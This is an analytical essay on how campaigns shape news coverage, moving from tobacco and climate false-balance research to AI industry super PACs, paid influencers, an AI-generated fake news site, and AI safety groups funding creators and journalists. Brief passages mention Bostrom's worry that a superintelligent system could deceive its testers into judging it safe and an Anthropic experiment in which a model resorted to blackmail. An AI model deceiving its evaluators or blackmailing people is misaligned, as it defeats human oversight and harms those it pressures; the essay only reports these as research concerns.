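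The gap between newspapers and scientists was statistically insignificant in 1988 and 1989 but significant in every year from 1990 to 2002. According to ScienceBlog, Boykoff and Boykoff also found that government officials, drawing on sceptics' claims, overtook scientists in 1989 and 1990 as the sources these newspapers cited most. That timing would fit a campaign, but it would also fit the normal course of an issue that moves from science into politics, where reporters start quoting politicians.

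Boykoff and Boykoff attribute their results to journalists' professional norms. They cite an earlier observation that balance serves as a "surrogate for validity checks", because the typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to test a scientific claim. On this account, reporters distorted the coverage and sceptics benefited. The study did not measure what any campaign contributed.

International comparisons suggest the campaign played a larger role. *Steering the Climate Discourse* (Aronczyk, Boykoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on newspapers in Brazil, China, France, India, Britain and the United States. That research found that coverage of climate scepticism was largely confined to the British and American papers. Reporters everywhere work to deadlines, so lack of time cannot explain the difference. Organised networks of climate sceptics, most of which began in the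 United States, could explain part of it. So could differences in party politics and in what each country's journalists regard as fair.

Boykoff and Boykoff's second measure is less convincing. They classified 78% of stories as balanced on what to do about warming, with options ranging from voluntary to mandatory, and treated this as a further departure from the scientific consensus. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem in reports on the science, but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because whether to tax carbon depends partly on values and costs, and a reporter can give both sides without misreporting any finding.

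### Whether false balance faded

McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2019 with 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people independently coded each of 4,856 articles, of which 2,662 took some position on the causes of climate change. Of those 2,662, 2,397 (90%) were accurate, 150 (under 6%) gave false balance, and 113 denied or minimised the human role.

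The fall from 53% to under 6% is too large for differences in method to explain, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. The later sample left out *The Wall Street Journal*, which probably made coverage look more accurate, but it included letters and opinion columns, which probably made coverage look less accurate. Three conservative titles were significantly less accurate than the rest: Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, the last two counted with their Sunday editions. Editorial outlook may explain their lower accuracy more than a misapplied rule about fairness does.

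The improvement suggests that reporters can stop applying the norm of balance to a settled question without abandoning the norm itself. McAllister and colleagues cite Brüggemann and Engesser, who found that journalists still quoted sceptics, but increasingly to dismiss them. They also cite several researchers who found that false balance persisted in particular places.

Campaigners also changed their arguments. Aronczyk and colleagues describe a move from denying climate change towards delaying action on it, by shifting responsibility to others, calling the problem impossible to solve, promoting remedies that change little and emphasising the downsides of every solution. *No End in Sight*, a review of research on misleading environmental claims, lists similar arguments from companies, for instance that rivals pollute more or that stricter rules would be economically irresponsible. An article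 could repeat all of these arguments and still count as accurate under McAllister and colleagues' scheme, which covers only the causes of warming.

### From press release to newspaper

Two researchers tried to connect campaign material directly to news coverage. In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell (2015) identified 164 organisations that promoted contrarian views on climate change and 4,556 people connected to them. Farrell compared all 40,785 texts that these organisations published on the subject from 1993 to 2013 with articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Times* and *USA Today*.

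The comparison used latent semantic analysis, which turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its vocabulary and themes. For two texts A and B, the similarity score is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom line corrects for length, so a long text gains no advantage. A score of 0 means the texts have nothing in common and 1 means they match perfectly.

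The average similarity between contrarian texts and news articles from the same year rose over the two decades, and was mostly between 0.15 and 0.25. Texts from organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations were more similar to the news than texts from other contrarian organisations, even after Farrell allowed for the organisations' type, age and wealth. Texts from richer organisations were not more similar to the news. Farrell concludes that whether an organisation belonged to a well-connected core of the movement mattered more than the size of its budget.

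However, similar wording is weak evidence of influence. A think tank that comments on the week's news will pick up the newspapers' vocabulary, and an article that debunks a think tank's report will resemble the report. Think tanks and newspapers will also both discuss a treaty in the year governments negotiate it. Donors may also have chosen organisations that were already good at attracting reporters. Because Farrell compared contrarian groups only with one another, the scores do not show whether the writing of environmental groups or scientists resembled the news even more.

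In *The Diffusion of a Debate* (2019), the sociologist Rachel Wetts traced influence in a better way, starting with press releases whether or not anyone had reported them. Wetts sampled releases from 1985 to 2013 in the database of PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, and kept the 1,768 that discussed climate change in some depth. Wetts then used plagiarism-detection software to compare them with all 34,948 articles on climate change in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* through 2014. The software flagged any string of eight or more words that matched or nearly matched. Wetts checked each match by hand, because an official phrase such as the full name of the UN climate convention could appear in both texts by coincidence.

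| Press releases | Share that newspapers quoted or paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Opposing action on climate change* | 14.0% |
| Supporting action* | 7.2% |
| From the largest businesses* | 16.0% |
| From the smallest businesses* | 3.6% |
| From business coalitions and trade associations | 15.7% |
| From scientific and technical organisations | 2.9% |
| All releases | 9.8% |

*Estimates from a statistical model that holds other characteristics constant.

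Press releases opposing climate action were about twice as likely to get coverage as those supporting it. The pattern held in both the liberal *New York Times* and the conservative *Wall Street Journal*, and Wetts found no sign that it had weakened since the mid-2000s. In Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020), Wetts says journalists seem to feel they must always include opposing voices.

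That may be right, but the doubled odds do not mean that opponents dominated the news. Only 10.4% of the releases opposed action, and they made up 18.4% of those that newspapers used, or roughly 30 releases over three decades. A reporter who wants a critical quotation has few opposing statements to choose from, so each one has a better chance of being used. If newspapers had quoted both sides equally often, opponents' advantage per release would have been far greater than two to one, because supporters issued many more releases. Quoting an opponent was also not always an error, because Wetts counted opposition to any remedy, such as a particular regulation, and a trade association could therefore be counted as an opponent without disputing the science. This may be why Wetts saw no decline in opponents' advantage over a period in which McAllister and colleagues found that coverage of the science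 was accurate.

Wetts's results also count against the idea that money buys coverage. An organisation's assets and revenue made no significant difference to how often its releases were covered, and neither did belonging to a heavily polluting industry. The number of employees mattered only for businesses, and Wetts suggests this is because reporters regard large employers as important to the economy and therefore newsworthy. But measuring coverage per release by matching text would not capture any advantage a rich organisation gains by issuing more releases or briefing reporters privately.

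Wetts warns that the causal explanations are speculative, because opponents may simply have written more striking releases. Another chapter of the thesis, later published as an article (Brown University, *Rachel Wetts Publishes American Journal of Sociology Article*, 2023), partly supports this possibility. Messages that appealed to values, emotions and identities received more coverage, as did economic appeals during downturns. A campaign's success would then depend a good deal on whether it offered editors what they already wanted.

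### Pressure from advertisers

A company can affect the news without sending a press release if a newspaper depends on its advertising. This is difficult to detect because content analysis can't count stories that editors drop. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by studying US car safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. Recalls are on the public record, so the researchers knew which events newspapers could have covered. Advertisers' and readers' interests also conflict over recalls, because manufacturers prefer less coverage of a faulty car and people who might be driving one want more.

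Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that advertised with them. If readers' tastes were the only influence, advertising should have made no difference. This is stronger evidence of commercial influence than anything in the tobacco or climate studies described above, because the design separates the motive to please advertisers from the motive to please readers, and the two usually operate together. It does not show that manufacturers threatened anyone. An editor may drop a story without being asked, to protect advertising revenue, and the resulting bias would not involve an organised campaign.

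Together, the recall study and Wetts's findings suggest that money may be better at keeping stories out of newspapers than at getting them in. This is tentative because the two studies cover different industries and kinds of spending.

Advertisers can also pay for material that looks like journalism. Aronczyk and colleagues report an investigation by Amy Westervelt and Matthew Green, who found that seven major news organisations, including Reuters, *The Economist* and *The New York Times*, had carried content or held events favourable to fossil fuel companies. The organisations' own advertising studios sometimes produced the content. This gave the companies a respected setting for their message, but it is not evidence that the organisations' reporters changed what they wrote.

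### Baum's warning about AI

In 2018, Seth Baum wrote two papers on whether the tobacco strategy could spread to AI. The papers concern superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group that studies threats to human civilisation. The institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises the first paper.

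Baum distinguishes two kinds of scepticism by their purpose. Intellectual scepticism aims at a better understanding of the question, and research depends on it. Politicised scepticism is doubt that someone expresses in public to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. One person can have both motives, and an honest sceptic's words can serve somebody else's campaign. Because two people could say the same sentence, one out of intellectual doubt and the other for political ends, researchers can't tell the two kinds apart by coding newspaper articles. They need evidence about motive, such as the internal documents that exposed the tobacco companies.

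Baum had several reasons to expect politicised scepticism about superintelligence. Large corporations were developing the technology and would want to protect their profits from regulation. There was already plenty of sincere scepticism for them to promote. Some of it came from computer scientists who remembered the "AI winters", periods when grand promises failed and funding collapsed, and wanted to protect their field from another round of hype.

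Such scepticism could be unusually effective, Baum argued, because the experts best placed to judge the danger are often the people building the technology, as if tobacco growers' own agronomists had studied whether tobacco causes cancer. The uncertainty would also be hard to remove, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe, whereas scientists can demonstrate the physics behind climate projections in a laboratory. And unlike cigarette manufacturers, some of the companies concerned, including Google and Facebook, control how a large part of the public gets its information.

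Baum made this prediction in 2018 but saw only hints of politicised scepticism at the time. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was civil. A survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects, had found only two that dismissed the risks. Baum also thought companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental good works. Baum acknowledged that the sceptics might be right, in which case even politically motivated scepticism could prevent harmful regulation.

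The theory is difficult to refute from public statements alone, because it can explain a company's playing down the danger as the tobacco strategy and its emphasising the danger as an attempt to improve its reputation. Only evidence of what the company was trying to achieve could count against either reading.

Baum's other paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), deals with false claims, whatever the motive behind them. One example is the psychologist Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, when dozens of projects were. Baum also counts as misinformation any claim that people present as true and later find to be false. One side of an unsettled dispute must then be spreading misinformation, though nobody yet knows which. For instance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a superintelligent system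 could trick its testers into thinking it safe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects testers to discover the problem before the system becomes clever enough to deceive them.

This is a reasonable way to think about the stakes of an error, but a reporter cannot use it to tell in advance which expert to discount. Baum's evidence on corrections is more practical. In psychological experiments, people read about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. A false claim in an early news report may therefore still influence readers after an accurate follow-up.

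Baum used "disinformation" to mean falsehoods spread to deceive. Baum considered corporations the most likely source because of their record, but also listed governments and "concerned citizens" who want to steer the debate. Baum again found only hints that AI companies were spreading disinformation.

### How well the analogy holds

The greatest difference between AI and the older cases is the state of the evidence. McAllister and colleagues could classify an article as falsely balanced because, by the estimate they cite, 97% of the relevant scientists agree that humans contribute to climate change. There is no comparable agreement about existential risk from AI. The AI researchers in the survey that Alexander cites were divided over whether the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe is as high as 10%. A reporter who quotes one researcher who fears extinction and another who thinks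 it very unlikely describes that disagreement fairly, and would distort it by leaving out either one.

A campaign can exist even when experts disagree. The tobacco companies began theirs more than a decade before the US Surgeon General's 1964 report declared that smoking causes lung cancer, and they were trying to delay that kind of agreement. Climate researchers detected distortion by comparing news coverage with the expert consensus. There is no such consensus on existential risk from AI, so anyone who alleges a campaign has to find planning documents, payments or copied text.

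Baum wrote only about superintelligence, where the tobacco analogy is weakest. The analogy works better for harms that AI has already caused. Investigators can establish whether a face-recognition system led police to arrest the wrong person, and they can measure whether hiring software rejects older applicants more often. If companies paid experts to dispute such findings and reporters gave those experts equal space, the situation would closely resemble what happened with tobacco.

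Some AI companies also differ from tobacco and oil companies in openly warning that the technology they are building could be catastrophic. Tobacco companies publicly denied that their product was dangerous, and ExxonMobil's publicity expressed doubt about climate change even while the company's scientists confirmed it. A campaign to persuade reporters that there is nothing to fear from AI would have to compete with the AI companies' warnings, so the industry seems unlikely to unite in denying the risks as tobacco companies did for decades.

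Later climate campaigns may be a better guide to AI than tobacco campaigns. A company can agree that a danger is real and still argue that a particular law is premature, that it would let foreign rivals take the market or that responsibility lies with users. An AI company could make these arguments while also warning about extinction, and some of them may be correct. Reporters would have no scientific consensus to check the arguments against, because they concern policy.

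Research on tobacco and climate is also little help in judging the opposite accusation, that AI safety advocates have manufactured alarm, because researchers have mostly studied campaigns to reduce concern about a risk. Farrell collected texts only from organisations that disputed climate science, so we cannot tell from the results whether environmental groups influenced the same newspapers. Wetts included both sides and found that supporters of climate action issued far more press releases than opponents, but newspapers ignored more than nine in ten of the supporters' releases.

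## How have AI companies and their allies tried to shape coverage?

The AI industry's biggest political spender is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors and election spending, so this network's money is easier to trace than a company's publicity budget. But the network spent most of its money on elections. There is less evidence of attempts to influence news organisations, and it comes mainly from journalists and watchdog groups who uncovered particular operations.

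### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future started in August 2025, when Fortune reported that the network would spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has given at least as much, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The Washington Times, in a summary taken from Wikipedia, says the network has raised more than $140 million in total.

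The AI influence network led by Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Moffatt and Vlasto present this as essential to economic security and to the race with China, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

OpenAI denies that the network speaks for it. It says that Brockman and his wife donated in a personal capacity and that the company neither funds nor directs the network. Obsolete disputes this separation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early talks about the need for such a group and helped set it up, though he says he has no part in running it. In June 2026 the director of the network's nonprofit arm called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied funding it. Senior people at OpenAI therefore helped create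 and pay for Leading the Future, but there is no public proof that the company directs it.

AI companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stronger safeguards and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The Public First and Leading the Future networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran unsuccessfully for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

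The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is more relevant to news coverage. Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that the group, which does not have to disclose its donors, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Moffatt and Vlasto promised to highlight AI's benefits for workers and to "expose and challenge the misinformation" that they said ideological groups were spreading.

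By August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) that the plan included spending on "earned media", meaning news coverage that an organisation gets without buying the space. This is the clearest sign that the group wanted to influence news stories as well as run advertisements, though it did not say how much it would spend on earned media or which reporters it would approach.

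The announcement was itself an information subsidy. Build American AI gave it first to Axios, which ran it as an exclusive. The article disclosed the group's budget and its ties to the super PAC, but it set out the group's case at some length and quoted nobody who opposes data centres.

Other supporters of data centres have tried to discredit opponents. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that wealthy technology investors were telling audiences that China pays local activists to oppose the projects. The investors could not directly link those activists to China, although the article does not rule out Chinese influence on the wider debate.

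### Paid posts and sponsored articles

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz found out because SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, invited her to take part. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, quotes the article at length in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

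Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. In a sample script, the influencer says they "just learned" that China is trying to beat the United States in AI and might obtain their children's data. One influencer who posts about motherhood told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important. She and another influencer labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. The group had started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and according to its briefing document, it now wanted left-leaning political commentators too.

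Lorenz had the offer, the script and a staff member's account of the purpose, so this is good evidence of a planned campaign, but it is not evidence about news coverage. Paying influencers lets a group reach the public without persuading a reporter or editor, and the best-known news story that came out of this campaign was Lorenz's exposé.

Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies and publishes the site Model Republic. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts from more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing a bill that would stop exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026, Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which found that more than 80 influencers on X had shared links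 that passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. Dowdell traced the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks, and found at least two dozen campaigns about AI.

Some of the articles also appear to have been paid for. Four of the five from the site Trending Politics were labelled "Sponsored" on that site. Another site, Upward News, sells advertisements written as editorials. It ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first tracked link to it within two and a half hours. A reader who followed such a link from a trusted commentator could easily have taken the article for independent journalism.

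The tracking links are strong evidence that one firm organised the posts, but they do not show who its clients were. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Many of the others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", and OpenAI's president probably would not want to pay for that. The message that America should sell chips to China is also hard to reconcile with Build American AI's warnings about Chinese technology. Several clients with different interests would explain this better than a single industry-wide plan. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the sites did not reply.

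### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from someone called Michael Chen asking for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen claimed to report for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had started in December 2025. The email already included the story's full title and offered only a written interview. In February Chen had emailed PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

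Calvin sent the email to Johnston, who concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly a computer program. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser included its editing tools, which let an operator enter background information, suggest questions for an "AI interviewer" and press a button to generate a draft. Another program then reviewed the draft for style, quotations and sources. Its records, also open to anyone who knew where to look, showed that it had marked 42 of the site's 94 articles as needing revision, but the site had published all 42.

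Johnston also ran the articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated 69% as entirely AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written and three articles as human-written. Such tools make mistakes, so the code is better evidence. At least one person, the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, seems to have been fooled. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of "independent journalists".

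About 15% of the articles, or roughly 14, concerned AI. They criticised Anthropic and the states that were regulating AI, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. Others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry or Republican candidates for the Senate. Johnston thought the mixture looked like a public relations firm's client list and traced a connection to OpenAI in four steps:

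| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm | Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or reposted two of the four X posts that linked to the site. Some articles suited Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes. | Moderate: several coincidences, but no record of ownership or payment |
| Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client. | Strong for a business relationship, weak for any joint work on Acutus |
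| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Moffatt, Targeted Victory's chief executive, co-founded the super PAC. | Strong |
| Leading the Future to OpenAI | Brockman is a major donor, and Lehane helped set up the network. | Strong for the two men, disputed for the company |

Even if every link is sound, together they do not prove that Leading the Future paid for the site. Novus could have run Acutus for its other clients, without Targeted Victory's knowledge. Johnston wrote only that the super PAC "appears" to be funding it, and Futurism said the links were "not a smoking gun", but the Tech Oversight Project stated as fact that Leading the Future was behind the site. The Tom's Hardware headline, *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, attributed the super PAC to OpenAI, as Johnston's headline had, though OpenAI disputes that connection.

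In a reply quoted by Obsolete, Leading the Future said that it had not known about Acutus until it saw the article, that an outside vendor appeared to have used the platform without the group's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The group effectively admitted that one of its contractors probably used Acutus, which Johnston had not been able to establish. The reply also suggests that Acutus served several customers, which would fit its odd range of subjects. Whether anyone at Leading the Future approved the work remains unknown. OpenAI has said that it gave no funding or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI. Johnston's article includes no reply from Hynes, Novus or Targeted Victory.

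Hardly anyone read the site. Apart from the four posts on X, Johnston found almost no mention of it through Google. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* calls it a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic and says that it published nothing new after the story broke. Its claims could still have reached people who never visited it, through newspapers or chatbots, because Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers and included files that invited AI companies' programs to read them. However, Johnston does not report any cases of this.

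Johnston is not a neutral investigator. The Midas Project campaigns for AI safety, and he says an anonymous X account linked to the same political network had targeted him personally. But the most important evidence about how Acutus worked was in public code that others could check.

### Is fear a form of advertising?

Critics also accuse AI companies of influencing coverage by frightening people. According to an essay in Undark, this might work because a public that believes AI could end human existence will also believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful and that the people building it are doing important work. The technology columnist Brian Merchant, cited in The Nation, describes talk of existential threats as a marketing strategy. The Nation adds that such talk helps established companies dictate the terms of regulation.

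In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode connects the warnings to the industry's need for money. Bode argued that AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to justify very high valuations, and that reporters helped by repeating whatever a chief executive said. In a later article, Bode argues that doomsday talk also prepares the way for laws that protect the companies from competitors, and makes executives seem less responsible for their own decisions.

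The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard thinks that, whether or not the executives were sincere, talk of extinction conveniently drew attention away from present harms. This claim is more modest than Bode's and easier to defend. If it is right, stories about present harms should have lost space when extinction was in the news, but Lennard offers no count of stories to show that they did.

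Lennard also concedes that AI stocks fell during the scare. This suggests that the warnings were poor advertising, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence. Investors may have feared regulation in the short run while coming to think more highly of the technology. A better test would be whether companies gain customers or investors after issuing warnings, but neither Bode nor Lennard reports such a test.

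Some people who issue warnings have little to gain financially. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September scare, wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon said he would not profit if his statements raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested. Bode replies that Coxon spoke up only after making a small fortune. Both could be right, since Coxon may have made that money at OpenAI, where he worked before joining Anthropic. Either way, resigning was a poor way to make money from Anthropic's shares. This counts against the accusation that Coxon's warning was marketing, but a company can benefit from an employee's sincere alarm without having planned it.

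Companies may also have reasons for alarm that outsiders cannot see. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) notes that their staff work with new models weeks before release and have early data on models that are months away. According to the article, this does not make the warnings sound better to people, who hear a company describe a catastrophe while it spends hundreds of billions of dollars to get there faster, and suspect either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing".

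The companies' lobbying is the most disputed evidence. If they spread fear to obtain regulation, they should welcome strict laws, but OpenAI's president helped to fund a network that opposes state AI laws and has spent millions to defeat an author of one. The Nation cites similar behaviour to support the charge that the fear is marketing. It asks why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to leave the European Union over regulation if AI was really so dangerous. That is a fair question about sincerity, but his threat undermines the idea that the company wanted regulation.

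Bode avoids the contradiction by saying companies want only rules that legalise their own conduct and burden their rivals. This may be true of some proposals but, like Baum's 2018 prediction, it is consistent with almost anything a company might do. The argument from lobbying also doesn't clear Anthropic, which has given money to the side that wants stronger safeguards. Its critics and defenders can disagree about whether it gave the money to get rules that suit it or because of its stated beliefs.

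The messages that the industry's political groups paid people to spread are evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole uses fear of extinction to sell its products. Build American AI's messages were about jobs, data centres and competition with China, and several of the campaigns that Dowdell found attacked "AI doomers". Only three of the articles in those campaigns took a cautionary line on AI. If the industry had decided that this fear helped sales, it would be odd for its best-funded political network to campaign against the people spreading it.

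This doesn't rule out a marketing motive at an individual company. Interviews with a chief executive cost almost nothing, so a company could use warnings as a deliberate strategy without the strategy appearing in its budget. Critics have shown that warnings can make a product sound impressive, but they have not produced an internal document showing that a company issued warnings for that purpose, comparable to the memo in which a tobacco company called doubt its product.

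### Effects on news stories

None of these investigations measured whether a campaign changed what news organisations published. Lorenz recorded prices and scripts, Johnston counted articles and links, and Dowdell counted influencers and campaigns. None of them compared the campaigns' material with newspaper text, which Wetts did for climate change.

The available figures concern elections. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats and lost the competitive general election race on which they spent the most. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in the races where money could have made a difference, most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' spending backed losers. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These results don't show whether news coverage changed. It could have become friendlier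 to the industry in places where its candidates lost, or stayed the same where they won.

Bores told The Intercept that the spending on the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). This is plausible, because a fight between wealthy donors over one candidate has the conflict and named individuals that editors look for. If he is right, Leading the Future drew attention to the regulation it opposed. But Bores had an interest in making this claim, and he gave no figures.

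Private pressure on newsrooms, such as OpenAI's complaint about a journalism fellowship, would be harder to detect than any of these campaigns. A complaint leaves no wording in an article that can be traced back to it, and nobody outside the newsroom knows which stories an editor decided not to run. There is no public list of the stories reporters might have written about AI, as there is for the car recalls that Beattie and colleagues studied.

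## How have AI safety advocates tried to shape coverage?

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared that AI could destroy humanity concentrated on persuading experts and officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* puts the cost of that effort in the hundreds of millions of dollars. AI safety groups are now also trying to reach the public by sponsoring videos, training influencers and paying the salaries of reporters at large news organisations. They announce much of this work themselves, so its planning and funding are easier to trace than those of Acutus or Urban Legend, but its effect on the news is just as hard to measure.

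### Paid videos and training for influencers

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired the journalist and filmmaker John Sherman to lead its work with the public. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, sets out plans for emotional video advertisements, new podcasts, partnerships with influencers and "targeted print and media placements". Sherman would also give interviews as the center's national spokesperson. He described extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". This is an organised campaign that sought news coverage, as did Build American AI's plan for "earned media". The announcement set no target for the number of news stories.

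Other groups pay people who already have an audience. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. Green took the sponsorship even though he has said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

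From January to March 2026, the Frame Fellowship brought 11 video makers and other creators to San Francisco for eight weeks to train them as communicators on AI safety. It required 60% of what they published to concern AI's effects on society, which could include lost jobs or catastrophe. Its co-founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the fellows produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 per piece. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received money or contracts from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and similar groups.

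In July, nearly 60 creators attended a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley called Plz Don't Kill Us, partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most established organisations working on existential risk. They had to post a video every day but could choose any subject, and the organisers worked hard to convince them that they didn't have to mention AI. The reporter who covered the bootcamp for Transformer, in an article also titled *Plz Don't Kill Us*, watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that argued against taking existential risk seriously. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, admitted that people have an incentive to agree with whoever runs a programme they enjoy. Yet one of the bootcamp's biggest successes, a video with more than 6 million views, helped the industry by correcting false claims about how much water data centres use.

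The investor Marc Andreessen, who helps fund the industry's super PACs, called the bootcamp's backers a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His firm had just finished an eight-week course for content creators. When Transformer asked the fellows whether they were manufacturing a fake grassroots movement, one replied that this fit the technical definition. The AI safety groups have been more open than Build American AI, whose influencers did not name their advertiser. But viewers can't learn who paid for a particular video from a press release about a training programme.

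These figures all measure views, not news coverage. Frame's co-founder lists news coverage among its achievements, but the articles were about Frame itself. The programmes may still affect what people later read, because one creator's vivid telling of a story can become the version that others repeat. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told creators at Frame's closing event that his video on an Anthropic blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The new title emphasised the most frightening detail in Anthropic's paper, which he had found deep in the text. The video then got 10 million views.

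### What the Tarbell Center pays for

AI safety donors' most direct connection to newsrooms is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that started in 2022. Its main programme gives reporters three months of training in AI and journalism, then places them at a news organisation for nine months. Past hosts include *Time*, Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Guardian*. According to Tarbell's *Fellowship* page, salaries range from $75,000 to $135,000, depending on experience and city. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

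The center also gives reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). In October 2026 it announced a much larger fund for news organisations, worth at least $10 million by the end of 2027. This money can pay for whole reporting teams (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The American public broadcaster NPR received the first grants, with $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and a separate $250,000 (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

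Two donors have supplied nearly all of the Tarbell Center's money. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records $25,993,457 received from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89%. It distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or 0.6%.

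The donors had aims beyond helping journalism. Open Philanthropy classified an earlier grant of $575,000 for the fellowship as part of its work to strengthen "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". In its own appeal to donors, also on Manifund, the center calls for AI to be reported at least as urgently as climate change. The center is therefore taking a position on how much coverage AI should get and in what tone, though not on what any particular story should conclude.

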